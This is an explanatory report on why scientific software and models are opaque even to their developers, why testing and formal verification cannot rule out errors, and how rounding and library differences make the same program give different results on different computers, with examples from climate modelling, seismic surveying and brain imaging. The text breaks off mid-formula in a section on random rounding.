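# Scientific software and models that their own developers cannot fully explain

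## What does it mean to be unable to explain a scientific tool?

Scientists in most fields now rely on computer programs for results that they could not work out by hand. Scientists first used computer simulation in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and it has since spread to fields including astrophysics, climate science, epidemiology, economics and medicine. The people who build such programs often cannot fully explain how a result came about, a condition that philosophers of science call epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know some of the steps, or some of the reasons why it works, that matter for judging its result.

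Source code is the text of a program, in a language that people can read and write. A simulation is a program that computes, step by step, the behaviour of a modelled system such as the atmosphere. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Its weights are the numbers that control how strongly one unit affects the next, and they determine the network's output. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights. In this report, a developer is anyone who writes, trains or maintains a scientific tool, while a user only runs it.

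*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) uses HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, as its main example. The model gives a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Suppose that one of its developers can read every line of the source code and say what it does, but cannot explain why the model gives 0.44 and not 0.32.

### Three requests for explanation

The colleague's "why" could be a request for any of the following:

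- **What steps ran?** A complete record of the computation would answer this.
- **Why did this input give this output?** The answer has to pick out what made the difference between 0.44 metres and some other figure.
- **Why does the tool succeed or fail at its task?** Here the colleague wants to know what makes the model a good or bad guide to the real sea level.

A developer may be able to answer one of these requests for explanation but not the others. Much of the disagreement over how to define opacity arises because philosophers have different requests in mind.

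### Too many steps to follow

Paul Humphreys introduced epistemic opacity into the philosophy of science in a 2004 book, where he was concerned mainly with the steps of a simulation. He wrote that many simulations are opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines the term more generally. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque to her, which is a stronger condition, if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know them all. Study can remove ordinary opacity but not essential opacity, and Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, whether they work alone or in groups.

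Simple arithmetic supports him. A person who checks one operation per second without stopping needs almost 32 years to check a billion. One core of an ordinary processor performs roughly a billion simple operations per second, so checking an hour of its work at that rate would take one person more than 110,000 years. A team of a thousand would still need over a century. Mathematicians have met the same difficulty with the four-colour theorem, whose proof required a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations.

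It is less clear which elements are "epistemically relevant", an objection Beisbart presses using a simulation from the climate model HadCM3. The simulation covers 400 years in 30-minute steps, or about seven million steps. If an element is the state of the model climate at a given time, a scientist can look it up in the output, and the simulation is not very opaque. If an element is a single addition, there are far too many for her to know, but it is doubtful whether any one of them matters. Humphreys himself concedes a similar problem with mathematical proofs, where one reader counts a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to include.

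He also overemphasizes speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to watch, as Creel (2020) points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, but a programmer can study it afterwards from the code and the logs. The obstacle is the size and complexity of a program, because checking it line by line could take longer than her lifetime.

### Checking every step is still not enough

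Even someone with time to check every computation in a simulation might be unable to explain its output. Beisbart imagines a "super-scientist" called Susan who knows and has checked every relevant computation. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she may not know that it passed 1 *because* it had been above 0.8 while two other variables were each above 0.1. She also may not know what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone wrong.

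Beisbart defines opacity by the difficulty of knowing and understanding why an outcome arose. Knowing why is easier. If a climate model gives a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres, a scientist can learn from a colleague that the model started from certain conditions and followed certain equations, and that the program solved those equations well enough. To understand why, she would have to infer what rise the model would give if somebody changed its treatment of clouds, and work backwards from a rise of 0.32 metres to a change that would produce it. The equations have no exact solution from which she could read off the answers, and there are too many numerical steps for her to work through.

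She could change the treatment of clouds and run the model again, as climate scientists routinely do. Beisbart replies that every run takes computing time, which she may not have, and that she would mostly learn the direction of an effect this way, seldom its size. The point about computing time is weaker, since computers get cheaper. He also cites a more telling case. In 2007, Collins and colleagues varied parameters in simulations of this kind and found only small differences in global mean temperature change. They wrote that the next stage of the work would be to understand why, so the extra runs had not yet given them an explanation.

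### Not knowing why a model works

The philosopher Eric Winsberg defines opacity differently. He wrote in 2018 that climate models are to some degree opaque to their users and developers, because the features that account for the models' successes and failures "are not always fully understood". This definition does not depend on the number of steps. Doboszewski and Elder, who quote both philosophers in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), call Winsberg's version the more general one.

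Following a tool's steps is different from knowing why it works, and someone can do either without the other. Nobody can follow every comparison made by a program that sorts a billion names alphabetically, so the program is opaque in that sense. But its developer can prove that the method always puts names in the right order, and she knows exactly why it succeeds. Ray Fair's 1978 model of elections, which Creel discusses, is the opposite case. It suggests that the party in power wins re-election if the economy is strong. Anyone can follow that inference, and the correlation is fairly robust, but later writers refused to accept it as a satisfying theory until somebody explained the processes behind it.

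Doboszewski and Elder apply Winsberg's definition to simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They conclude that these simulations are opaque, which they take as a sign that current understanding of the models is limited. Another obstacle in climate science is holism, the claim that scientists can test a complex model only as a whole and so cannot attribute a failure to one part.

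### Where the opacity comes from

A person may also fail to understand a tool for reasons that have little to do with computation. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), a study of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity.

A system can be hard to explain for three reasons. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state withholds how the system works. For example, courts in the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is not especially complex, according to its documentation, but its owner keeps it proprietary. The second reason is lack of training, which leaves a person unable to read code even when it is available to her. The third is scale, together with the way machine learning works. A trained system may weigh thousands of small factors at once, and people do not reason that way.

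Secrecy can be solved by publishing the code, and lack of training by teaching people to read it. Neither remedy helps with scale, because the developer already has the code and can read it. Scale is therefore the only source of opacity that affects developers as well as users, so Creel sets the other two aside.

Experts from several fields often work on one simulation, so a developer who understands the ocean may be a layperson about clouds. Programming languages also hide their inner workings to make programming easier. Creel gives the example of a ready-made Python function for integration, which may treat data differently than the programmer expects and still return a number.

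### Algorithm, code and run

Creel then asks what exactly a skilled developer fails to see, and distinguishes three levels.

- **The algorithm** is the set of rules by which the program turns an input into an output. Developers can lose sight of it even in a program that they wrote themselves. Climate models, for instance, accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory.
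- **The code** is the particular way in which the program carries out the algorithm. To know this level, a developer must understand how the parts of the code together bring about the result, and reading the lines is not sufficient. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same quantity with two standard software packages and found coding errors of which their field had been unaware.
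- **The run** is what happened on one occasion, on one machine, with one set of data. Cosmic rays can flip single bits in the electronics of telescopes that scientists send up on balloons. No amount of study of the algorithm or the code would reveal that.

A developer can understand a tool at one level without understanding it at another. With a small neural network, for example, she can trace every number through the layers to see how the code produces its answer. She may still be unable to state the rule the network follows to classify images, because training set the weights and nobody wrote the rule down.

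### Example: a brain-imaging package

Suppose a hospital research group uses a software package to measure the thickness of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The package removes the skull from a magnetic resonance scan, draws the boundary between grey and white matter, and measures the distance from that boundary to the brain's surface. For one patient, it reports a thin patch that the radiologist cannot see on the scan, and she asks why.

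A researcher may be unable to explain how a scanner's software cleaned up an image because the manufacturer does not disclose it. She may also be unable to explain a software package whose source code is public, because she does not program. She then writes to the package's lead developer, who knows how to program.

A developer of brain-imaging software may be unable to fully explain why it drew a boundary where it did on a patient's scan. She knows the algorithm's original rule for drawing the boundary, but other programmers have since added exceptions for difficult scans, and she can no longer fully state the rule the package applies. A slight error in removing the skull from the image can also shift the boundary several stages later, and no single file in the code shows this. The result can also depend on the conditions of a particular run. The patient may have moved in the scanner, or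 the hospital may have installed a different version of a mathematical library.

She can send the radiologist a log of every stage that ran, but neither of them will be able to tell from it whether the thin patch comes from the patient's brain, the skull removal or the movement. Even if they work that out, they still will not know why the package does well on most scans and badly on a few.

### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose?

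The radiologist and the developer face the same package, but it is more opaque to one than to the other. Humphreys's general definition allows for this because it refers to a particular person at a particular time. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, concludes from this that opacity comes in degrees. A process can become less opaque to the same person as they learn. Essential opacity limits how far they can reduce it, but they may still be able to reduce it a good deal.

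His example is a pendulum of length *L* that swings under gravity *g*. Its angle θ obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (*g*/*L*) sin θ = 0.

For swings of any size, scientists solve this numerically on a computer. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ (at 10 degrees the difference is about half a per cent), and the equation becomes

d²θ/dt² + (*g*/*L*) θ = 0.

This has an exact solution for a pendulum released from rest at the angle θ₀:

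θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(*g*/*L*) · t).

With this simplification, anyone who knows the mathematics can work out what would happen under other conditions. A pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to complete a swing. The climate modeller could not reason this way about her 0.44 metres. The simplification fails for large swings, so somebody has to know when it applies. San Pedro considers the objection that expert knowledge only moves the opacity elsewhere, and he grants that no such complete solution is available for most complex systems.

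What someone needs to know about a tool also depends on their purpose. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, physicists keep only about 100 of the 600 million collision events they detect each second. Creel reports that one group considered using neural networks for the sorting, a change some physicists called "a nightmare". An engineer who wants the sorting to keep pace with the detector may need to know only how fast and accurate the network is. A physicist searching for an unknown particle also needs to know why the network discards an event, because the event can't be recovered.

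Beisbart notes that if opacity is tied too closely to what people want to know, a process stops being opaque to anyone who takes no interest in it. He instead judges opacity from the position of the average scientist who has built a tool, knows the model and its implementation, and has just run it for the first time.

Others doubt that opacity always depends on the person. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that some writers treat opacity as a property of the system, while others treat it as the situation of the people who deal with the system. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning is not caused by a person's limits and would remain even if those limits changed. If he is right, more time and better training would make no difference in those cases.

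### Understanding the tool and understanding the world

A scientist can learn about the world with a tool she cannot explain. Biologists, for example, studied cells through microscopes without knowing much optics. Whether a scientist is justified in trusting such a tool is a separate question. Some philosophers answer it with computational reliabilism, the view that a good record of correct results can justify trusting a tool that nobody understands.

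Understanding the world requires an explanation as well as correct results, but the explanation can come from a part of the work that isn't opaque. Doboszewski and Elder cite an argument by the philosopher Helen Meskhidze about cosmologists who use machine learning alongside simulations of how matter clumps together in the universe. The simulations already include the physics that matters for how large structures form, and Meskhidze holds that the cosmologists' understanding depends on that physics, however opaque the learned model is.

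An opaque tool helps scientists less when they have no such background. Roxlo and Reece, two physicists whom Creel quotes, expected a neural network that sorts collision events to be of limited use for understanding new physics. It might correctly pick out the unusual events without showing physicists what made them unusual.

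## Can testing show that a large program is free of errors?

To test a program, a developer runs it on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. She can do this despite epistemic opacity, because she doesn't need to understand why the program works. But testing cannot show that a large program is free of errors, because nobody has time to try more than a tiny fraction of what the program can do. It can show that errors are rare in a particular kind of use if someone knows the correct outputs, but for many scientific programs nobody does.

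### Too many paths to test

The philosopher John Symons and his co-author Jack Horner have made the best-known case against relying on tests. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that scientists cannot know the distribution of errors in a typical program of more than about 300 lines, meaning how often it goes wrong and under what conditions. They argue as follows:

1. In a science that uses no software, researchers can describe errors at least partly with ordinary statistics. They draw a random sample, often of only about 100 cases, and infer how the rest behave.
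2. Nobody can be sure that this works for software. Statistical methods require the errors to follow the distribution of a random variable. Programs are full of conditional statements ("if x, then do y"), and errors in such programs need not meet that requirement.
3. Without statistics, the only known general method is to test every path through the program.
4. Testing every path takes too long in all but the shortest programs.

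A path is one possible sequence of instructions through a program, fixed by the outcome of each branch. Suppose line 5 sends the computer to line 100 if a mass is below 10 units, and otherwise to line 6. That branch creates two paths. A second branch after it makes four, and a third makes eight. A program of *M* lines with one two-way branch every *N* lines therefore has about 2^(*M*/*N*) paths. Symons and Horner put the average in real software at about one branch every ten lines, so a 1,000-line program has about 2^100 paths, or about 10^30.

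At one path per second, testing every path through the 1,000-line program would take about 4 × 10^22 years, nearly three trillion times the age of the universe. In a later paper, *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) suppose that each test takes only as long as light needs to travel one metre. The job would still take about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Most scientific programs are much longer, with more than 50,000 lines.

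They say that a 300-line program has about 10^8 paths and that a team could test them in five to ten years. The correct number is 2^30, or about 10^9, which would take 34 years to test at one path per second. The error hardly matters, because the number of paths doubles with every ten lines. A team that tested a thousand times faster could handle a program only 100 lines longer.

The conclusion does not imply that sciences that use software are less reliable than others, as Symons and Horner explain in a note in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*. If nobody can describe the errors in the software, nobody can make that comparison.

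### Do all the paths matter?

The formula counts some paths that can never occur. If a program checks at line 50 whether a mass is below 10 units, and checks again at line 700 without having changed the mass, the formula gives four paths but only two are possible. The formula also overcounts when a program makes 100 checks in a row and stops at the first one that fails, because such a program has only 101 paths. It can undercount when a program has loops, because a branch inside a loop can go a different way on each repetition. The formula is therefore a rough guide, but most scientific software still has far too many paths to test them all.

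Primiero (2014) points out in *On the ontology of the computing process and the epistemology of the computed* that the choice of programming language also affects the number of paths. Conditional statements are less important in Haskell, for example, than in Java or C, so two programs that solve the same scientific problem may differ in how much they branch. Horner and Symons (2014) answer in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science* that the number of paths in a given piece of software is often definite, regardless of who uses it. Both points can be true, because a developer can reduce the number of paths by writing the program differently but still has to test the program she ends up with.

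She can save far more work by testing the parts separately. Suppose a 1,000-line program consists of ten functions, each with ten branches in a row. Each function has 1,024 paths, so all ten take 10,240 tests, or less than three hours at one per second. This works only if the functions affect one another solely through the values they exchange, and each function supplies those values in the form the next one needs. Two functions can each pass every test and still fail together if one sends a temperature in Celsius and the other reads it as kelvin.

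Evidence also suggests that most failures have simple causes. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report in *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing* that combinations of relatively few conditions caused software failures in a variety of domains. If no failure depends on more than two settings, testing every pair of settings is enough. A program with 20 on/off options has more than a million combinations, but a dozen well-chosen runs can cover every pair. However, a tester cannot know in advance that no failure depends on three or more settings. Kuhn and colleagues also restrict the method to variables with a small set of discrete values, whereas many scientific inputs, such as temperature and pressure, vary continuously.

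Even testing every path through a program would not prove it correct, because a path can work for some inputs and fail for others. The instruction *y* = 1/(*x* − 3) has only one path, and it fails when *x* is exactly 3. A test with *x* = 5 covers the path but misses the error. Continuous inputs are therefore also a problem for Symons and Horner's claim that testing every path would reveal the distribution of errors in a short program.

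### Sampling runs instead of paths

A tester can also ignore the paths and draw inputs at random. If the program fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the probability that *n* independent runs all succeed is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose that 3,000 runs produce no failure. If the failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, regardless of how many paths the program has.

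Statistics can apply to software even though a program's errors may follow no convenient pattern, because the tester supplies the randomness by drawing the inputs at random. Each run either fails or succeeds, and that outcome is a random variable however many branches the program has.

Symons and Horner discuss a related practice called soak testing, in which engineers run a program for a long time and analyse the failures. They object that the resulting statistics describe the observed behaviour, and that nobody can infer from them how errors are distributed in the software itself. They are right if the aim is to locate the errors. By "characterizing" a distribution, they mean stating all the necessary and sufficient conditions that describe it, which no sample can do. A scientist who wants to know how often her results will be wrong needs much less information than that.

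To estimate a program's failure rate, a tester needs inputs that resemble those of real use. Symons and Horner give the example of the software that controls a car's airbag. Nobody needs to test it at speeds above 300 miles per hour, so nobody knows what it would do at such speeds. This is harmless for an airbag, but scientists often run a program to learn about conditions that nobody has observed, and a failure rate measured under familiar conditions may not hold there.

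Sampling also takes a long time when failures must be very rare or each run is slow. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. If a simulation takes a day, even 3,000 runs one after another take more than eight years.

Any practical set of tests will miss some errors. In *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, the computer scientist Hatton cites a study of IBM products by Adams, who found that about a third of all faults took more than 5,000 years of running time to cause their first failure. One such fault may never cause a failure in use. But a program with 1,000 of them, each causing a failure once in 5,000 years, would fail about every five years, and fixing any single fault would barely change that rate.

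Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, replies that other sciences have the same problem. Scientists generalize from a limited number of observations because they cannot observe every case that a law of nature covers, just as testers cannot try every path through a program. He is right that we should not demand certainty from software when no other part of science offers it. But generalizing is riskier with programs. A physicist who has measured a spring under loads of 1 and 2 kilograms has some reason to expect an intermediate result at 1.5 kilograms. In a program, a small change in an input can cross a threshold and trigger instructions that no earlier test reached.

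### When nobody knows the correct output

All of these methods assume that the tester can recognize a wrong answer. To do that, she needs a test oracle, an independent way of knowing the correct output. A program that sorts names has an easy one, since anyone can check that the names are in order and none is missing. Scientists usually write a simulation because they have no other way to get the answer, so they often have no oracle.

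Comparing a program's output with real-world observations only partly tests its code. Nobody can check the HadCM3 climate model's figure for sea-level rise until 2100, and even then the comparison would test the model's equations and code together. A program with no coding errors can still solve the wrong equations, and two errors can cancel out and produce a realistic figure.

In some fields, the observations needed to check a program's results will never be available. Hatton's example is seismic surveying, in which geologists send sound into the ground and use software to turn the echoes into a picture of the rock. He argues that drilling a well does not show whether the picture was right, because drilling disturbs the rock. Geologists may have a rough idea of what to expect, but it is not accurate enough to reveal a software error that shifts a result by a few per cent.

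Developers can test special cases that have exact solutions, such as the small swings of the pendulum in the previous section. But a correct result for small swings is little evidence that the code is right for large ones. Developers can also compare programs that different teams wrote for the same task. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong or the teams were not solving quite the same problem. Writing *N* versions costs about *N* times as much as writing one. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because experiments have shown that independent teams sometimes write programs that fail on the same inputs.

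### The T experiments

Between 1990 and 1994, Hatton led two large studies of scientific software, known together as the T experiments. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (Wilson, 2021) reviews both.

In the first experiment, T1, Hatton examined several million lines of C and Fortran 77 from many industries. He used static analysis, which inspects source code without running it, so he needed no oracle. The tool looked for inconsistencies such as mismatches at interfaces, where one part of a program passes data to another. It found a mismatch in one of every seven interfaces in Fortran and one of every 37 in C. Hatton judged roughly 30% of the Fortran code and 10% of the C code to be untestable by any standard.

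These figures weaken the case for testing parts separately, because the faults were in the connections between parts. They do not show how often the programs gave wrong results, because a mismatch may be in code that rarely runs or may do no harm on a particular machine.

The second experiment, T2, measured the results themselves. About 15 companies had independently developed large Fortran packages for processing seismic data, using the same or similar published algorithms. Hatton and his co-author Roberts gave nine of these packages the same data and parameters, and compared their outputs as the processing went on.

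The packages agreed to six significant figures at the start but to only one or two at the end, and geologists needed three to position a gas well reliably. The average difference grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. The differences were not random, which made them more likely to mislead someone reading the final picture.

Hatton considered other possible causes, rejected them, and blamed faults in the software. The best evidence for this is that the packages' results moved closer together each time the developers used feedback to find and correct a fault. Some of those faults had gone unnoticed through years of use. But because there was no oracle, Hatton could not say whether the packages were converging on the correct answer.

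In T2, Hatton and Roberts compared the numerical results of nine packages, all from the seismic industry, so the experiment is strong evidence about seismic software but only suggestive about other kinds. T1 covered many fields but did not measure numerical results. Later writers have sometimes overstated these findings. Symons and Horner, for example, write that about 15 randomly chosen programs from diverse scientific fields all gave results with at most one significant digit.

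Programs can also disagree for reasons other than faults. In 2019 Malik and colleagues compared five programs that map the seafloor from sonar echoes. Users had often seen differences of more than 5 decibels between maps made from the same data, meaning that one program reported an echo more than three times as intense as another did. Malik's team asked the developers for intermediate results and found large differences at the first stage they examined, just after the programs had read the raw data. Wilson notes that some of the differences came from assumptions about the underlying science and others from how the calculations were done. In either case, a user who has only one of the programs has no sign that its results are in doubt.

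Better engineering would presumably remove some of these faults. In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, Newman blames modellers for not adopting sound practices. But the seismic companies already had better quality control than most of the software industry.

### Low defect counts in climate models

Climate models seem to do much better. Pipitone and Easterbrook (2012), in *Assessing Climate Model Software Quality*, measured the defect density (reported defects per thousand lines of code) of three leading models. They counted defects from bug-tracking systems and from the comments programmers leave when they change the code. All three models had very low defect densities compared with well-known open-source projects of similar size.

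Hatton gives a typical range of 1 to 10 remaining defects per thousand lines of released software, and perhaps 0.1 for some very good systems. Even at 0.1 per thousand lines, a program of a million lines would contain 100 defects.

A low defect count can mean that a program has few defects or that nobody has looked hard for them. *Low defect density implies climate code less, not more, reliable* (2012), a Shape of Code blog post on the study, raises the second explanation as an objection. For example, if a program of 100,000 lines has 200 defects and its developers find half of them, its measured density is 1 per thousand lines. If another program of the same length has 1,000 defects and its developers find 5% of them, its measured density is 0.5 per thousand lines, half that of the first program, even though it has five times as many defects.

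The missing oracle makes this objection more serious. Users notice and report it when a word processor loses a paragraph, but they may have no way to notice that a climate model's temperature is slightly too high. But climate scientists study their models' output closely as part of their research, and may catch errors that users of ordinary software would overlook. It is not possible to tell from the defect counts alone which effect is larger. Easterbrook himself wrote on his blog that the result "may well be meaningless", because the usual measures of software quality do not apply well to large scientific simulations.

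Defect density also doesn't measure how much each defect matters. One wrong sign in the sunlight calculation could ruin every result, while a hundred misspelled labels would change none. The two findings don't contradict each other, because T2 measured how faults affected results and the climate study counted the faults people reported.

### Checking relations between outputs

A developer who doesn't know the correct output may still know how two outputs should be related. In metamorphic testing, she runs the program, changes the input in a particular way, runs the program again, and checks whether the output changed as it should.

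The pendulum shows how this works. If she measures time in the rescaled unit τ = *t*√(*g*/*L*), its equation for swings of any size becomes

d²θ/dτ² + sin θ = 0,

which contains neither the length *L* nor gravity *g*. Two pendulums released at rest from the same angle therefore take the same time to complete a swing when measured in τ. In ordinary seconds, the rule that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long is therefore exact for large swings as well as small ones, so she can test the program where the simple solution no longer applies. If the program gives 2.1 seconds for one pendulum and 4.6 for another four times as long, it contains an error, even if she does not know either of the correct times.

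The test will miss any error that preserves the relation. If the programmer typed 9.0 for *g* instead of 9.8, every swing would take about 4% too long, but quadrupling the length would still double the time. The test would also miss the error if the programmer wrote θ in place of sin θ. Testing a different relation would catch that mistake, since a wide swing of a real pendulum takes longer than a narrow one and the faulty program would give the same time for both.

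Each relation rules out some errors. The developer has to find the relations from her knowledge of the subject and decide how exactly they should hold. The developer of the brain-imaging package, for example, could swap left and right in a scan and check that the thin patch moves to the other side with the same thickness. A small discrepancy might come from rounding, or it might be legitimate if the package compares each scan with a template of an average brain, whose halves are not identical.

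### Proving that a program is correct

In formal verification, the developer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and proves mathematically that the code satisfies it. The proof applies to every input the specification allows, not just to tested examples.

A proof can cover many paths at once. For example, an instruction might change *x* to −*x* if *x* is negative and otherwise leave it alone. Whichever branch the run takes, *x* is then zero or greater, and the next step of the proof can use that fact without treating the two branches separately. A sequence of 100 such instructions would need about 200 small proofs, whereas testing every path would need about 10^30 runs.

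Few programs are so easy to prove correct. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed this style of proof in the late 1960s, but Symons and Horner, following a 2008 survey by Emerson, report that it had limited use in practice. The work could grow exponentially with the size of the theorem, and someone often had to devise a proof strategy for the particular problem. Failure to find a proof did not show that the program was wrong.

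Model checking automates much of the work. The developer describes a system as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and an algorithm determines whether a required property always holds. If it doesn't, the algorithm can often produce a counterexample. Engineers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states this way, so a huge number of states does not by itself make a complete check impossible. A model checker also found design errors in a control system meant to help buildings withstand earthquakes. Some of these errors would have made the buildings less resistant.

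Symons and Horner accept these successes but deny that they carry over to software in general. A complete description of an ordinary program has at least as many possible sequences of states as the program has paths, so developers usually check a simplified description. The result then applies to the simplified version, and someone has to show that the real program matches it. The checking tool and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, are also programs and may contain errors.

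In a 2019 paper, Symons and Horner make a more ambitious argument, that nobody can completely verify any program that does arithmetic. The axioms of arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of infinitely many other mathematical structures, some with extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Symons and Horner require a separate check for each structure, which would take forever. A reviewer objected that the unusual structures are not what people mean by arithmetic. Another problem is that a single proof can cover every structure, because anything proved from the axioms is true in all structures that satisfy them. The argument from the number of paths is much more persuasive.

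The specification is a more practical limit on proving a program correct. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that many real programs have specifications that are too complex, and change too often, for formal verification to be easy to justify or manage. Climate models have both problems. Scientists keep revising them, and each revision could require a new proof. The specification would also have to include a formula for how clouds behave. A proof could show that the code calculates that formula correctly, but not that real clouds follow it.

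## Why can the same program give different results on different computers?

A program free of coding errors can still give different results on two computers if the rounding, software libraries or hardware differ, even when the code and data are the same. This numerical variability affects even a single program, whereas the T experiments compared different seismic packages. A developer can rarely explain such a discrepancy fully, because it may begin in the last digit of one number among billions.

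### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most scientific numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation. Each number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets its scale. The usual format, double precision, keeps 53 binary digits (bits), or about 16 decimal digits. Single precision keeps 24 bits, or about seven decimal digits. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number the format can hold.

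Near 10^16, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so the computer cannot store 10^16 + 1. It rounds that sum to 10^16. As a result,

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0, but

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1.

The two lines are mathematically the same sum, but the computed answer depends on which operation the processor does first, even though it follows the rounding rules correctly both times.

The error is large here because the two huge numbers cancel, and rounding has already removed the digit that should remain. The rounding error in a typical operation is only about one part in 10^16, which would not matter in any measurement.

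### How a tiny error grows

Small errors become important when later steps amplify them. If an error of 10^−16 doubles at every step, its size after *k* steps is

10^−16 × 2^*k*.

This reaches 1 when *k* = 16/log₁₀ 2, or after about 53 steps.

A simple model of an insect population can give different results depending on how its formula is typed. If *x* is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum, next year's is 4*x*(1 − *x*). One programmer might type the formula that way and another might type 4*x* − 4*x*², which is equal in algebra but produces different rounding errors. These errors double each year on average, so after 50 or 60 simulated years the two programs give unrelated populations.

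Weather simulations also amplify small errors, though more slowly. If an error doubled every two simulated days, 53 doublings would take 106 days. Two runs of the same climate model would then have different storms for nearly all of a 400-year simulation, but their long-term averages might still agree.

Many calculations shrink rounding errors instead of amplifying them. In a simulation of a cooling cup of coffee, the temperature difference between the coffee and the room shrinks at every step, and so does any earlier rounding error. The number of operations in a program is therefore a poor guide to how much its results will vary between computers.

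An error can also grow suddenly at a threshold. If a program rounds a number down to a whole number, 3.0000001 becomes 3 but 2.9999999 becomes 2. If the program uses the result to decide how many times to repeat a calculation, it will repeat it a different number of times.

### What differs between computers

Several parts of a computer system can change the rounding or the order of operations without anyone editing the program:

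- A compiler may rearrange a calculation to make it faster. It may also combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once where separate instructions would round twice.
- Mathematical libraries supply functions such as the exponential and the cosine. They calculate approximations, and a new version of a library may give a different last bit.
- Parallel processors divide a long sum into pieces, add up each piece separately and then combine the totals. Eight processors group the numbers differently than sixteen do. If the program adds the totals in whatever order they arrive, even two runs on the same machine can differ.

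Besides rounding, the order in which a computer lists files can change a program's results. Python's standard function for finding files, for example, does not guarantee the order in which it lists them. Suppose a chemist is studying a molecule that can take ten shapes. One set of files contains the energy of each shape, and another contains the signal each shape should produce in an instrument. Her script pairs the first energy with the first signal, and so on down the lists. If both lists are in alphabetical order on her computer, the script works. On a colleague's computer, the two lists may be in different orders from each other, and the script will then pair the energy of one shape with the signal of another.

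This is an ordinary coding error that appears only on some machines. The chemist can fix it by sorting the file names, and there is no doubt which result was wrong. But when results differ because of rounding, both may be equally legitimate.

### Brain scans on two versions of Linux

In *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015) measured how much such differences matter in brain imaging. They ran three major software packages, FSL, FreeSurfer and CIVET, on two computer clusters with different versions of Linux, one with a mathematical library from 2006 and the other with a library from 2013.

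The effect depended on the task. FSL's program for removing the skull from a scan gave identical results on both clusters. Its program for sorting brain tissue into types gave very slightly different results for all 150 people tested. The differences were much larger when FSL outlined small structures deep in the brain.

To compare two outlines *A* and *B* of the same structure, Glatard and colleagues used the Dice coefficient,

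2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|),

which is twice the volume the outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. It is 1 if the outlines are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Most of the coefficients were above 0.9, but some were much lower, and the lowest was 0.59. If two outlines of equal size have a coefficient of 0.59, each leaves out 41% of the other. Only 286 of the 2,250 outlines were identical on both clusters.

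The researchers then recorded the program's calls to the mathematical library and found where the runs first diverged. For one person's scan, the first 43 million calls gave the same results on both clusters. Then the cosine function returned answers that differed by a single bit. Fewer than a million calls later, the two runs were calling different functions. The program used rounded numbers to decide how often to repeat some of its loops, which plausibly explains why the runs took different paths.

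In another test, researchers used independent component analysis to separate 37 recordings of brain activity into patterns. The patterns differed between computer clusters for 12 people, exactly those whose head movements the software had corrected slightly differently. The corrections differed by less than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre in position and less than a tenth of a degree in angle, but a later step that adjusted the brightness of the images greatly amplified the difference.

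The libraries were seven years apart and most outlines agreed well, so these results don't give a general failure rate for brain-imaging software. Part of the brain-activity analysis also starts from random numbers, and when the researchers let these vary, two runs on the same cluster differed about as much as runs on different clusters. But they also found effects on cortical thickness in some brain regions with FreeSurfer and CIVET, so the thin patch the radiologist sees on her patient's scan may be an effect of the hospital's version of Linux.

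Scientists can prevent many of these differences by packaging a program with its libraries in a software container that can run on other machines. *Accurate simulation of operating system updates in neuroimaging using Monte-Carlo arithmetic* (Salari, Chatelain and colleagues, 2021) argues that this hides the instability without removing it. The packaged software will eventually have to change because of security updates and obsolescence. A container also makes a result repeatable without showing how much of it depends on rounding.

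### Random rounding

A developer who wants to know how sensitive her program is to rounding could install it on dozens of different computers. Random rounding, a form of Monte Carlo arithmetic, lets her simulate those differences on one. It works as follows:

1. She uses a tool that adds a small random error to the results of floating-point operations, or only to those of functions in the mathematical library.
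2. She runs the program several times on the same data. Each run receives different random errors.
3. She measures how much the outputs vary.

The tool replaces a result *x* with

*x* + 2^(*e* − *t*) ξ,

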